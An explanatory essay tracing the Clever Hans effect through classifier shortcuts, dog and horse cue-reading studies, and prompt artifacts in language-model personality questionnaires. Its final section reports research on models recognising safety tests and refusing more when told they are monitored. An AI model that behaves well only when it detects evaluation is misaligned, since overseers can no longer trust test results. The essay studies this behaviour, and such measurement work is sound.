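A laboratory with results for 35 segments can report only the one that came out as expected. The same selective reporting is possible with classifiers. The JABS team turned eight classifiers into 72 measures by recording the number, total duration and average length of bouts over three time periods. Researchers therefore have to choose their main measure in advance or correct for the number of comparisons.

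Automation has not made blinding routine. Bhola and colleagues found that several of the papers they reviewed did not clearly state whether the experimenters knew the animals' treatment or genotype when assessing behavior.

### A learned version of the Clever Hans effect

Hans gave right answers by using a cue that his questioners had overlooked. Image classifiers can also give right answers by using an irrelevant feature, which machine learning researchers call a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates relying on a shortcut with Clever Hans behavior.

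Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two programs that recognized horses and other objects in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both scored very well. To find out why, the team used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the program's score for "horse" among the pixels of the picture so that

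sum of all pixel contributions = the program's score

If the score is 10 and the pixels in one corner add up to 7, that corner contributed most of the score. For the neural network, the important pixels were on the horse and rider. For the other program, an older type of classifier, they were often in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, and when they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

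Ordinary testing could not expose this, because the test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same tags. The neural network had a shortcut too. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the borders. For airplanes the filling was usually plain blue, and the network used it to recognize them. People looking at individual heat maps had missed this, and the team found it only by using a program to sort all the maps into groups.

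The same thing can happen in an animal study if all the treated mice appear on one camera or under one lamp. A classifier that works from body points has fewer irrelevant details to use than one that works from whole images, but it can still use an animal's position in the cage. Researchers can copy the Ferrari test by putting the cap on a control mouse and checking whether its score changes. They should also keep segments of the same video from appearing in both the training and test sets, as in *Automatically annotated motion tracking identifies a distinct social behavioral profile*. Otherwise a program can succeed by recognizing the video. But if all the videos come from one laboratory, this separation will not reveal a shortcut that they all share.

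Removing human labels does not solve the problem. Kauffmann and colleagues used related methods and found such shortcuts widespread in models that had learned without labels (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024). They point out that a flaw in an unsupervised model can do wider damage than one in an ordinary classifier, because developers build many different applications on the same model and the flaw may affect all of them.

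The JABS team proposes choosing between two experts' classifiers by preferring the one whose scores are more heritable, meaning that more of the variation between mice comes from their genes. This avoids relying on anyone's opinion about the behavior. But coat color is also highly heritable, and the team's own grooming classifier did somewhat worse on albino mice, which stand out less under infrared light. A classifier that partly measured coat color could therefore look better by this standard.

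### When software is as good as a blind coder

Automated scoring protects against observer bias as well as blind coding does if the laboratory meets four conditions:

- The people who labeled the frames and behaviors, and those who named any segments, did not know the groups.
- The researchers fixed the program, its settings and its thresholds before comparing the groups.
- The program makes similar errors in each group, which a blind coder has checked on a sample from each.
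- The program scores every recording, except those excluded under rules written in advance.

Many laboratories do not check the software for similar errors because it seems impartial. Suppose a group of black mice and a group of white mice each attack 100 times, and a classifier finds 90 percent of the attacks by black mice but only 70 percent of those by white mice. It will count 20 more attacks by black mice, although the two groups attacked equally often and nobody expected or wanted a difference.

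Software that meets these conditions has an advantage over a blind coder, because another laboratory can run it on the same videos and get the same scores. Like blind coding, it guards against bias only in the scoring. It would have counted Clever Hans's taps correctly, but he would still have stopped at the right number because his questioner's head moved.

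## Cue reading as an ability in dogs and horses

Hans could notice when a questioner's head moved by a fifth of a millimeter, which is a remarkable skill. These movements made it hard to test whether he could count, but researchers now study how animals read people as a subject in its own right.

The psychologist William McGuire thought that researchers' views of other artifacts, the unintended influences that distort a study's results, change in a similar way. Rosnow and Rosenthal summarize his account in three stages. At first, researchers don't notice an artifact, and they deny that it exists when someone points it out. Later they treat it as a nuisance to remove or control. Eventually they study it because it is interesting.

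Pfungst controlled the cues available to Hans with blinders and with questioners who did not know the answer, and later laboratories built equipment to limit such cues. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs* (Schmidjell, Range and colleagues, 2012) mentions an apparatus that minimizes contact between experimenter and animal, and tests that use projected images instead of a live person. By the late 1990s, several laboratories were deliberately giving dogs human signals to see which ones the dogs could use. These studies still need controls, because an animal that reads people well may be using a different signal from the one under study.

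### Dogs and pointing

The usual test is the object-choice task. An experimenter hides food in one of two containers without letting the animal see which, then gives a signal, such as pointing to the right one, and the animal chooses. An animal that ignores the signal will be right about half the time. Trials without a signal show whether the animal can find the food by smell. Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010), in *What did domestication do to dogs*, list pointing, head turning, gazing and nodding among the signals that dogs can use.

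In 2002, researchers at Harvard University and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology compared dogs with other species on this task. When the experimenter looked at the right container, reached toward it and marked it with a wooden block, nine of eleven dogs used the signal, compared with two of eleven chimpanzees.

The team then tested seven adult dogs and seven adult wolves, all raised by people. The experimenter pointed at the container with the food, pointed while looking at it, or did both and also tapped it. Every dog beat chance with at least one of these signals, but no wolf did. As a group, the wolves narrowly beat chance when the experimenter pointed and looked. Neither species beat chance without a signal. In a memory test that involved no human signals, five dogs and five wolves did equally well.

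Finally, the researchers tested 32 puppies between 9 and 26 weeks old. Some lived with families, while others lived with their littermates in a kennel and saw people for only a few minutes a day. The two groups did equally well, and the older puppies did no better than the younger ones. The researchers concluded that dogs had acquired the skill through domestication.

ManyDogs, a consortium that ran the same pointing test at 20 research sites and published the results in 2023, found a much smaller effect. An experimenter knelt between two cups and pointed at one for two seconds with the arm on the far side of the body. In half the trials, the experimenter first made eye contact with the dog and called its name. In the other half, they looked down and cleared their throat. In an earlier pilot study in Vienna, 61 dogs chose correctly 60 percent of the time with eye contact and 53 percent without.

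In the main study, 455 dogs completed all the trials. They chose correctly 53 percent of the time with eye contact and 52 percent without it. Both figures were significantly above chance, but 53 percent is only about one more correct choice in 33 trials than guessing would give. When the experimenter gave no signal, the dogs were right 51 percent of the time. Another 235 dogs did not finish, and if they were less motivated or more confused, leaving them out probably raised the average.

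The type of pointing may explain the low scores. Some earlier studies found that dogs reliably follow a cross-body point from a distance only if the person is standing. In *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication* (Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues, 2025), the experimenter also knelt but pointed with the arm nearer the bowl and held the point for three seconds. Twenty pet dogs wore goggles that recorded where they looked.

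| Experimenter's signal | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Pointing and looking at the bowl | 72% |
| Pointing while facing forward | 64% |
| Looking at the bowl | 57% |
| Pretending to throw a ball toward the bowl | 50% |
| No signal | 42% |

The dogs scored significantly above chance only with the two kinds of pointing. With pointing and looking combined, eight of the twenty dogs were right in all six trials. A dog that was guessing would have had a 1 in 64 chance of doing this, so twenty guessing dogs would produce fewer than one perfect score on average.

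The pretended throw, a control, turned the dogs' gaze toward the correct side about as much as pointing did, but it didn't help them choose. The dogs were therefore not simply going wherever something had moved.

Results also vary between populations. *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions* reports that dogs followed pointing 76 percent of the time in Germany, 70 percent in Mongolia and 67 percent in Madagascar, all significantly above chance. The rates in Peru (68 percent) and Vanuatu (59 percent) were not significantly above chance, though only eight dogs in Peru had valid trials.

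### Horses and human attention

Horses do worse than dogs at the object-choice task. According to *The Responses of Young Domestic Horses to Human-Given Cues*, adult horses can find the right container when it has a marker on it, or when a person points at it and the hand is close to it or stays in place while they choose. They fail when the person points briefly from a distance, or only looks or turns toward the container.

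One explanation is stimulus enhancement, in which a hand or marker makes the nearby container more noticeable. The horse walks to the hand and finds the food without understanding that anyone meant to tell it something. Consistent with this, horses often approach the hand or marker before they investigate the container. But horses have also followed a brief point made close to the container and ignored a person tapping on it, even though the tapping should have been more noticeable.

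Leanne Proops and Karen McComb asked whether horses can tell who is paying attention to them. *Nay to Prey* describes their experiment, in which horses chose between two people with food. In three versions, the inattentive person turned their whole body away, turned only their head away, or faced the horse with closed eyes. The horses preferred the attentive person in all three. In a fourth version, one person faced the horse with their body but looked away, while the other turned their body away but looked at the horse. The horses did not prefer the person looking at them in that version.

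Horses notice closed eyes but can't use a person's gaze to find food. The two tasks require different skills. A horse can solve Proops and McComb's task by approaching whoever faces it, if it has learned that people who face it are more likely to feed it. In the object-choice task, it has to use the direction a person is facing to find something elsewhere. Hans did use the direction his questioner faced to choose colored cloths, but von Osten had been rewarding his correct choices for years.

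In *Horses with sustained attention follow the pointing of a human* (Ringhofer, Trösch and colleagues, 2021), two people pointed, but they had paid different amounts of attention while the food was being hidden. The horses that watched the people attentively followed the pointing of the one who knew where the food was. This may mean that horses can judge who is well informed. Because only some of the horses did this, a new study that selected attentive horses beforehand would be more convincing.

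### Keeping one cue and removing the rest

In a pointing study, the experimenter has to know where the food is, so researchers can't blind everyone and have to remove every cue except the pointing. ManyDogs taped a treat inside each cup so that the cups smelled alike, and had the experimenter look at the floor while the dog chose. The handler sitting behind the dog was supposed to bow their head and close their eyes.

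Near the end of data collection, ManyDogs discovered that handlers at 12 of the 20 sites had kept their eyes open, and that at eight sites some of them had seen where the food was. Dogs at those eight sites did no better than dogs elsewhere. This is only mildly reassuring, because the dogs scored just 53 percent, so there was very little success for cueing to explain.

Schmidjell and colleagues tested the owners' influence directly, with 69 dogs that each made 20 choices. Each owner held the dog and was told not to influence it. The owners believed only one pot contained food, but both always did, so every choice was rewarded. The researchers varied what else the owners believed.

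| What the owner believed | Did the experimenter point? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (the owner wore a blindfold and earphones) | Yes | Dogs followed the pointing |
| The food was where the experimenter pointed | Yes | Dogs followed the pointing |
| The food was in the other pot, and the dog should smell it | Yes | Dogs followed the pointing |
| The food was in a pot that the experimenter had named | No | Dogs chose at random |

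The three groups that saw pointing did not differ significantly. But with about 17 dogs in each group, only a difference of roughly d = 0.7 or more would have reached significance, so the comparison could have missed a moderate influence. The last group is better evidence because its owners thought they knew the answer and the dogs had no other signal to follow. None of its 17 dogs chose the named pot more often than chance.

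A second experiment asked owners to send their dogs to a particular pot with gestures and commands. Ten of sixteen dogs chose that pot more often than chance. When the experimenter had first pointed to the other pot, only two of fifteen did. Owners can therefore influence their dogs' choices, but in this task they had to signal openly. The finding doesn't rule out unintentional cueing by handlers of detection dogs, who lead the search and decide what counts as an alert.

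Other researchers have dealt with possible cues after testing. Schmidjell and colleagues describe an earlier pointing study by Hauser and colleagues that dropped 19 percent of its trials because a coder saw a person make a mistake, such as releasing the dog too early. Nobody had tested whether these mistakes affected the dogs, and deleting trials gives researchers another chance to select their data. Preventing the mistakes or blindfolding the owner is safer.

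### A dog that fetched from another room

Rico was a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of more than 200 toys and other objects. Kaminski (2004), in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, describes a test that kept the owner's spoken word but removed cues from the owner's gaze and posture. The researchers divided 200 of the objects into sets of ten. The owner waited with Rico in one room while the experimenter laid out a set in another, then rejoined them and told the owner which two randomly chosen objects to ask for, one after the other.

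Rico could not see either person while he searched. He brought the right object 37 times out of 40, where guessing would have produced about four correct choices. The owner's tone of voice could still have given him information, but it would have had to distinguish one object from nine others, which would make it equivalent to a name.

### Dogs and sound buttons

Some owners teach their dogs to use a board of buttons that play recorded words such as "outside" or "play". Videos of these dogs raise the same doubts as the stories about Hans. The owner may look at the door while pressing "outside", and viewers don't see the videos the owner did not post.

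Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024), in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses*, tested whether dogs understand the buttons when people press them. They visited 30 dogs at home. One researcher covered the buttons with colored stickers and hid in another room. A second researcher, who did not know which word each color covered, heard over headphones which color to press, and music in the headphones masked the recorded word. The owner sat in the room wearing a sleep mask and headphones, unable to see or hear the trial.

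The researchers also protected the scoring from bias. Coders who did not know the hypotheses watched one minute of video that began after the press, with a black rectangle covering the people. They recorded whether the dog approached or looked at the door, its toys or its food bowl.

After "play", the odds that a behavior was directed at toys were about seven times the average across the three words, and after "outside", the odds that it was directed at the door were also about seven times the average. The increase in frequency would be smaller. If 20 percent of behaviors were directed at toys on average, odds seven times as high would mean about 64 percent. The estimates are very uncertain, with intervals from about 1.4 to 56 for "play" and 1.5 to 45 for "outside". The dogs did not respond clearly to food words, possibly because the researchers rarely came at mealtimes.

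The people in the first experiment were blinded, but the dogs might have learned where each button was instead of what it said. In a second experiment, the owners of another 29 dogs therefore also spoke the words aloud, and the dogs responded similarly to speech and to buttons. These owners weren't blinded, since they knew which word they were saying. They wore mirrored sunglasses and were told not to interact with the dog for a minute, which removes some cues but not all. A test could control for both button position and cues from the owner by playing the words from a hidden speaker while the owner wore headphones.

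One of the study's authors worked for FluentPet, a company that sells these buttons, which is a reason to value the blind coding and the preregistered analysis plan.

### Domestication, learning or a relationship

Many researchers see cue reading as a social ability shaped by domestication. On this view, people kept and bred the dogs that responded best to them, and puppies are now born ready to attend to human signals. *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (2021) compared dog and wolf puppies between 5 and 18 weeks old. The dog puppies were more attracted to people, made more eye contact and read gestures better, but the two species did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control.

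Other researchers explain dogs' skill at reading human cues as ordinary learning. A pet dog sees hands deliver food every day and learns that good things happen near them, much as Hans learned to watch for the movement that came before a carrot. Völter and colleagues note that shelter dogs and others with less exposure to people do relatively poorly on pointing tests, which suggests that dogs need experience to do well.

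The Belgian philosopher Vinciane Despret objects to treating the animal as the only one that reads cues. She argues that Hans also taught his questioners' bodies, without their knowing it, to move in ways he could understand, so that horse and questioner produced the performance together. Pfungst's own results give her some support, since one man's eye movements changed to match the arm movements he got in reply.

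In the same five-country comparison, dogs saw where someone hid food, and their owners had to work out the place from the dogs' behavior. Owners were right 82 percent of the time in Vanuatu and 56 percent in Germany, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The dogs in Vanuatu had been the worst at following pointing, so a dog and its owner can communicate well in one direction without doing so in the other.

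This shows that people also read dogs, but not that people and dogs adjust to each other. To test that, researchers could follow new owners and their dogs over several months and have each dog work with its owner and with an equally experienced stranger. If Despret is right, the pairs should improve together, and their skill should not transfer fully when the dog works with the stranger.

### Separating domestication from learning

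The domestication and learning accounts make different predictions about animals with different experience.

| Animals tested | If domestication built in the skill | If animals learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Puppies with little human contact | As good as family puppies | Worse |
| Adult dogs with little human contact | As good as pets | Worse |
| Wolves that people have raised | Worse than dogs | As good, given enough experience |

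The evidence is divided. The kennel puppies in the 2002 study did as well as family puppies, which favors domestication, while shelter dogs' poor results favor learning. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* reports that wolves performed at chance at four months, when dogs already did better, but that adult wolves did as well as adult dogs. These groups had only seven or eight animals each, and the difference at four months was barely significant.

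ManyDogs hoped that eye contact would help show whether dogs take pointing as communication or have learned that hands predict food. If they take it as communication, they should follow it only when the person first addresses them, whereas if they have learned that hands predict food, they should follow it either way. The scores were similar, at 53 and 52 percent, as expected from learning, but the dogs hardly followed the pointing at all, so the experiment could not show much about what made them follow it.

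The two accounts could both be right. Domestication may have made puppies more interested in people, and a puppy that watches people more will learn sooner what their movements mean. A better experiment would raise dog and wolf puppies the same way, but give half of each species much more human contact, and teach them all two signals, pointing and an arbitrary one such as a light above the correct container.

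If dogs learned to follow pointing faster than wolves but were no faster with the light, domestication would probably have prepared them for human signals in particular. If dogs were faster with both, they might be easier to train in general. If human contact made a large difference and species made little, learning would be a better explanation than domestication.

Even a clear result would not show what a dog thinks pointing means. *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* describes evidence that dogs treat pointing as an order to go somewhere rather than as information about where something is. But dogs ignored the gesture when they had better information, and they followed children's pointing as often as adults', which would be surprising if they were obeying orders.

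### Why reading people says nothing about arithmetic

Reading people and calculating are separate abilities, and a horse could have both, either one, or neither. Hans's skill at reading cues therefore does not show that he could not count, as skeptics have concluded. Nor does it make the old claims about him less foolish, as admirers have argued on the grounds that a horse able to read such tiny movements must have been intelligent. The evidence against Hans's arithmetic is that he failed when nobody present knew the answer. If he had passed those tests, his skill at reading people would not have counted against him.

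To test arithmetic, a researcher removes the cue by having someone who does not know the answer pose the problem. Testing cue reading requires giving the cue without a problem, as Pfungst did when he bent forward without asking anything and Hans began to tap.

Fetching objects from another room showed that the dog Rico was not relying on his owner's posture, but Kaminski also claimed that he could learn a new name after hearing it once. When his owner asked for an object by an unfamiliar name, Rico brought the one new object among seven familiar ones in seven of ten sessions. He may have chosen it because it was the only object without a name, and may not have learned the new name. Putting the objects in another room does not rule this out. In a later study, a Yorkshire terrier named Bailey passed the same kind of test but repeatedly failed to choose correctly between two objects whose names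 she had supposedly learned this way.

A dog that follows a pointing hand may not understand what the person can see. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, dogs first learned from their own experience what they could see through new kinds of barrier, but they did not use this knowledge to infer what a person behind the barrier could see.

Bastos and colleagues tested only how dogs respond to buttons that people press. *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations* examines the dogs' own presses and argues that owners are unlikely to have prompted them, because the dogs pressed so often, and much more often than their owners did. But an owner can prompt a dog many times a day without pressing anything. A stronger test would give the dog information that the owner lacks, for example by letting only the dog see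 which of two toys a stranger puts outside the door, and then check whether the owner can identify the toy from the dog's presses.

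## Prompt wording that cues a language model's trait scores

A dog in a pointing study may use cues the experimenter never meant to provide, such as a handler's glance or a smell on a cup. A language model in a questionnaire study receives only text, usually all written by the researcher, so the possible cues are easy to list. Deciding which of them should influence the answers is harder, because the model needs most of the text to answer at all.

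### How a questionnaire becomes a prompt

The Big Five Inventory has 44 short phrases, such as "is talkative", that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To give it to a model, a researcher typically writes a prompt with a persona, an instruction, one item and the answer options, and asks for a single symbol in reply. A program repeats this for every item.

Each part of the prompt can change the score:

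- **Persona text.** One persona is a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga and puts off financial reviews. If a persona is described as "very kind", the prompt has nearly supplied the answer to an item about kindness.
- **Instruction.** It may ask the model to rate a statement, or to answer quickly without overthinking.
- **Item wording.** "Is talkative" can become "has a lot to say".
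- **Option labels and order.** The options may run from 1 to 5, from A to E or from I to V, and may start with either end of the scale.
- **Earlier items.** If one prompt contains twenty items, the model's tenth answer can depend on the items around it and on its first nine answers.
- **Signs of a personality test.** The instruction may announce one, or the items may make it obvious.

Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, tried to limit the last two. They used true-or-false statements from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire. Each prompt was a first-person passage about someone reviewing an old test result. The passage stopped just before the answer, and the model completed it. They sent each statement separately, so no answer could influence another.

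Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found in *Model Hypnosis* that text fragments irrelevant to the question can shift a model's answers.

### The distance between two sets of answers

Schwager and colleagues used the 1-Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart the answers to two prompts were. It is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one set of answer probabilities into the other, where moving all the probability by one scale point counts as 1.

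Suppose the same question, asked in two ways, gives these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second prompt | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Running total, first | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Running total, second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Gap between totals | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each gap is the probability that has to cross from one option to the next, so the distance is the sum of the gaps:

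0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.7 points

Here the average answers (3.7 and 3.0) also differ by 0.7, because all the probability moves in one direction. But if one prompt always produced a 3 and another produced 1 and 5 equally often, the averages would be identical even though the distance would be 2 points.

### Five personas and 625 ways to ask

Schwager and colleagues wanted to know how much of a model's answer comes from the persona and how much from wording that should not matter. They chose five different personas and wrote or collected five versions, meant to be equivalent, of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona's wording, the instruction, the item and the option symbols. Combining these gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts per item for each persona, or 3,125 per item for all five personas.

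They ran these prompts on 13 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

The table gives the average distance between two equivalent prompts for the same persona and item, in points on the five-point scale.

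| Model family | Big Five, smallest model | Big Five, largest model | Dark Triad, smallest | Dark Triad, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (1 and 8 billion) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Ministral (3 and 14 billion) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 (0.6 and 14 billion) | 1.05 | 0.58 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4 (E2B and E4B) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Two equally reasonable ways of asking the same question therefore produced answers that differed by about half a point to a full point. Larger models gave more consistent answers in the Llama and Qwen families but not in the other two.

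In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and the Llama models to the symbols. A researcher who checks only whether paraphrased items give the same score would miss these larger effects.

To compare these effects with the effect of the persona, Schwager and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers each part of the prompt explained:

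artifact share = variation explained by the four other parts / (variation explained by the four other parts + variation explained by the persona)

Suppose the choice of persona explains 20 percent of the variation, the instruction 14, the symbols 10, the item wording 4 and the persona wording 2. The last four total 30 percent, so the artifact share is 30 / (30 + 20), or 60 percent. The persona explained almost none of the variation in the smallest models and more in larger ones, but even at 14 billion parameters the artifact share exceeded 50 percent for some Big Five items. On the Dark Triad, the median artifact share was between 80 and 100 percent in most models.

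A share above 50 percent is less damning than it sounds, because the formula compares four parts of the prompt with one. If all five mattered equally, the share would be 80 percent. The share also depends on how different the personas are. A description of someone's hobbies has little bearing on how a model should answer a question about manipulating people, and Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the Dark Triad figures. More sharply contrasting personas would lower the share even if the model remained just as sensitive to Roman numerals. The average distances avoid this problem because they compare prompts for the same persona.

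Some of the "equivalent" versions also differ in meaning. One rewording turns a persona who sometimes puts off financial reviews into one with financial struggles. This should have made persona wording look more influential, yet persona wording was among the weakest factors. One of the five instructions mentions a psychological evaluation, another mentions a personality assessment, and the other three mention neither, so part of the instruction effect may be the model's reaction to being tested.

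Most of the models gave 10 to 15 percent of their probability to text that was not one of the answer options, and Schwager and colleagues rescaled the rest. These invalid answers don't explain the results, because the two largest Qwen models gave about 2 percent or less to such text and their answers still moved by about 0.6 points.

The study leaves out large commercial models, reversed answer scales and human respondents, whose answers also shift with wording. Its models answered with step-by-step reasoning switched off, a setting that can affect answers as much as any wording. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, increasing the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest and obedience to harmful requests barely changed until 90 percent of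 the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the share rose.

Schwager and colleagues also measured single answers, while a trait score on the Big Five Inventory averages about nine answers. If a set of symbols makes a model agree more with everything, reverse scoring cancels part of the error. If a prompt makes the model choose admirable answers, reverse scoring doesn't help, because the model will agree with the flattering items and disagree with the unflattering ones.

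### Answers that make a good impression

People taking a personality test tend to describe themselves as a little better than they are, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Higher scores are considered desirable for every Big Five trait except neuroticism.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found the same tendency in models from 2023 and early 2024. They gave the models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new session for each batch. GPT-4's scores on every trait moved in the desirable direction when the batches were larger.

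| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Scores changed by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. A person who moved that far from the average would pass nearly 40 percent of the population. The shift persisted with paraphrased items, shuffled orders and different temperatures.

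Salecha and colleagues think the models infer from the items that they are taking a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality questionnaire more than 90 percent of the time. But a larger batch also changes other things, such as how far the model's later answers may follow its earlier ones. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the information about the test. When the prompt said the question came from a Big Five survey, GPT-4's scores shifted with one item about as much as they did with five items and no such statement.

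Whether a model recognizes the test does not determine how far its scores shift. When prompts contained ten items instead of one, the scores of the two Claude 3 models shifted by 0.29 and 0.62 standard deviations. GPT-3.5's scores shifted by 0.48, although it identified the questionnaire only 45 percent of the time.

A tendency to agree with everything cannot explain the whole shift either. When the researchers rewrote all the items in reverse, with negations, the shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations.

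The number of items changes GPT-4's scores, but the experiment doesn't establish which score is right. The one-item scores aren't necessarily its real personality, because they are all fairly close to 3, the middle of the scale, and a model would also get such scores by avoiding a commitment.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) avoided this problem by giving the models personas with known trait levels. They tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families with 50 personas each. In one prompt they told the model to answer honestly as the persona, and in another they told it to make the best possible impression.

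On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction moved all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were significant. Okada and colleagues then put 60 statements into 30 pairs. The statements in each pair concerned different traits but were about equally flattering, and the model had to indicate which one described the persona better. In this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

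The paired format made the scores somewhat worse at recovering the personas' intended traits, though most correlations stayed at 0.5 or higher. Part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

The experiment measures how far models shift when told to impress, which may differ from what they do without that instruction. Two of the models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how flattering each statement was, although Okada and colleagues checked these ratings against human norms.

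### Self-reports that do not match behavior

A trait score can be steady and still predict little of what a model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models trained to follow instructions personality questionnaires and then behavioral tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, winning points for good cards and losing them for bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides.

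Research on people predicts the direction of many links between a trait and a task, such as extraverts taking more risks. Among the models, only about 24 percent of these links were significant, and 52 percent of those went in the direction found in people, which is about chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82 percent of its links in the human direction.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. The agreeableness score rose sharply (regression coefficient 3.95), but the tendency to give in to the user's opinion hardly changed (0.03, p = 0.67).

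The tasks may be flawed as well as the questionnaires, since a card game designed for people may not measure risk-taking in a program that has nothing at stake. Even so, an agreeableness score can predict whether a chatbot will flatter its users only if the two are linked, and Han and colleagues did not find a link.

The same models had given more consistent questionnaire answers than versions without instruction training. Those answers were evidently not reliably linked to behavior, so getting the same result from a repeated questionnaire is not enough to validate it.

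### Recognizing that a test is under way

A model may recognize a personality questionnaire as a test. Developers worry more about models recognizing safety tests, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test may behave worse with real users.

Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to 12 models. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family outscored the older ones.

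The wording of the question also affects this measurement. On two sets of test transcripts, GPT-5.4 flagged almost none as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89 percent when asked where the interaction came from. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best questions separately for each model. Asking at all may also introduce the idea of a test.

Many current models produce written reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search it for unprompted remarks about being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not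 substantial evidence about the model either way.

OpenAI also reran 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with simulated tools, and found signs of test awareness in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs and 2.8 percent of runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra's runs drew 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol's. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 percent, so stated awareness does not explain Astra's better record, though awareness that never appears in the written reasoning still could.

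Investigators examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as well as its text. They judged that an awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the published figures do not show whether this made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness had increased in Claude Sonnet 5 but had so far affected behavior only modestly.

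Adding the cue on purpose is the cleanest test. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, sent 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests to four open-weight models in English and five Indian languages, with one of five short notes before each request. A model judge coded whether each reply was a refusal, without seeing the note, the language or the model's name. The table shows the change in refusals, in percentage points, compared with a note that didn't mention monitoring.

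| What the note stated | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Replies are logged to improve the product | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Replies are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| This is a safety evaluation (as a machine-readable tag) | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a scored safety evaluation (in a sentence) | +13.8 | +3.9 |

Although the second note doesn't mention a test, it raised refusals more than the first did, so the models were reacting to what the reviewers would look for and not just to being recorded.

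In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models, working on long tasks for OpenAI, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation was about moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. Orne likewise distinguished between human volunteers knowing that they are in an experiment and knowing its hypothesis.

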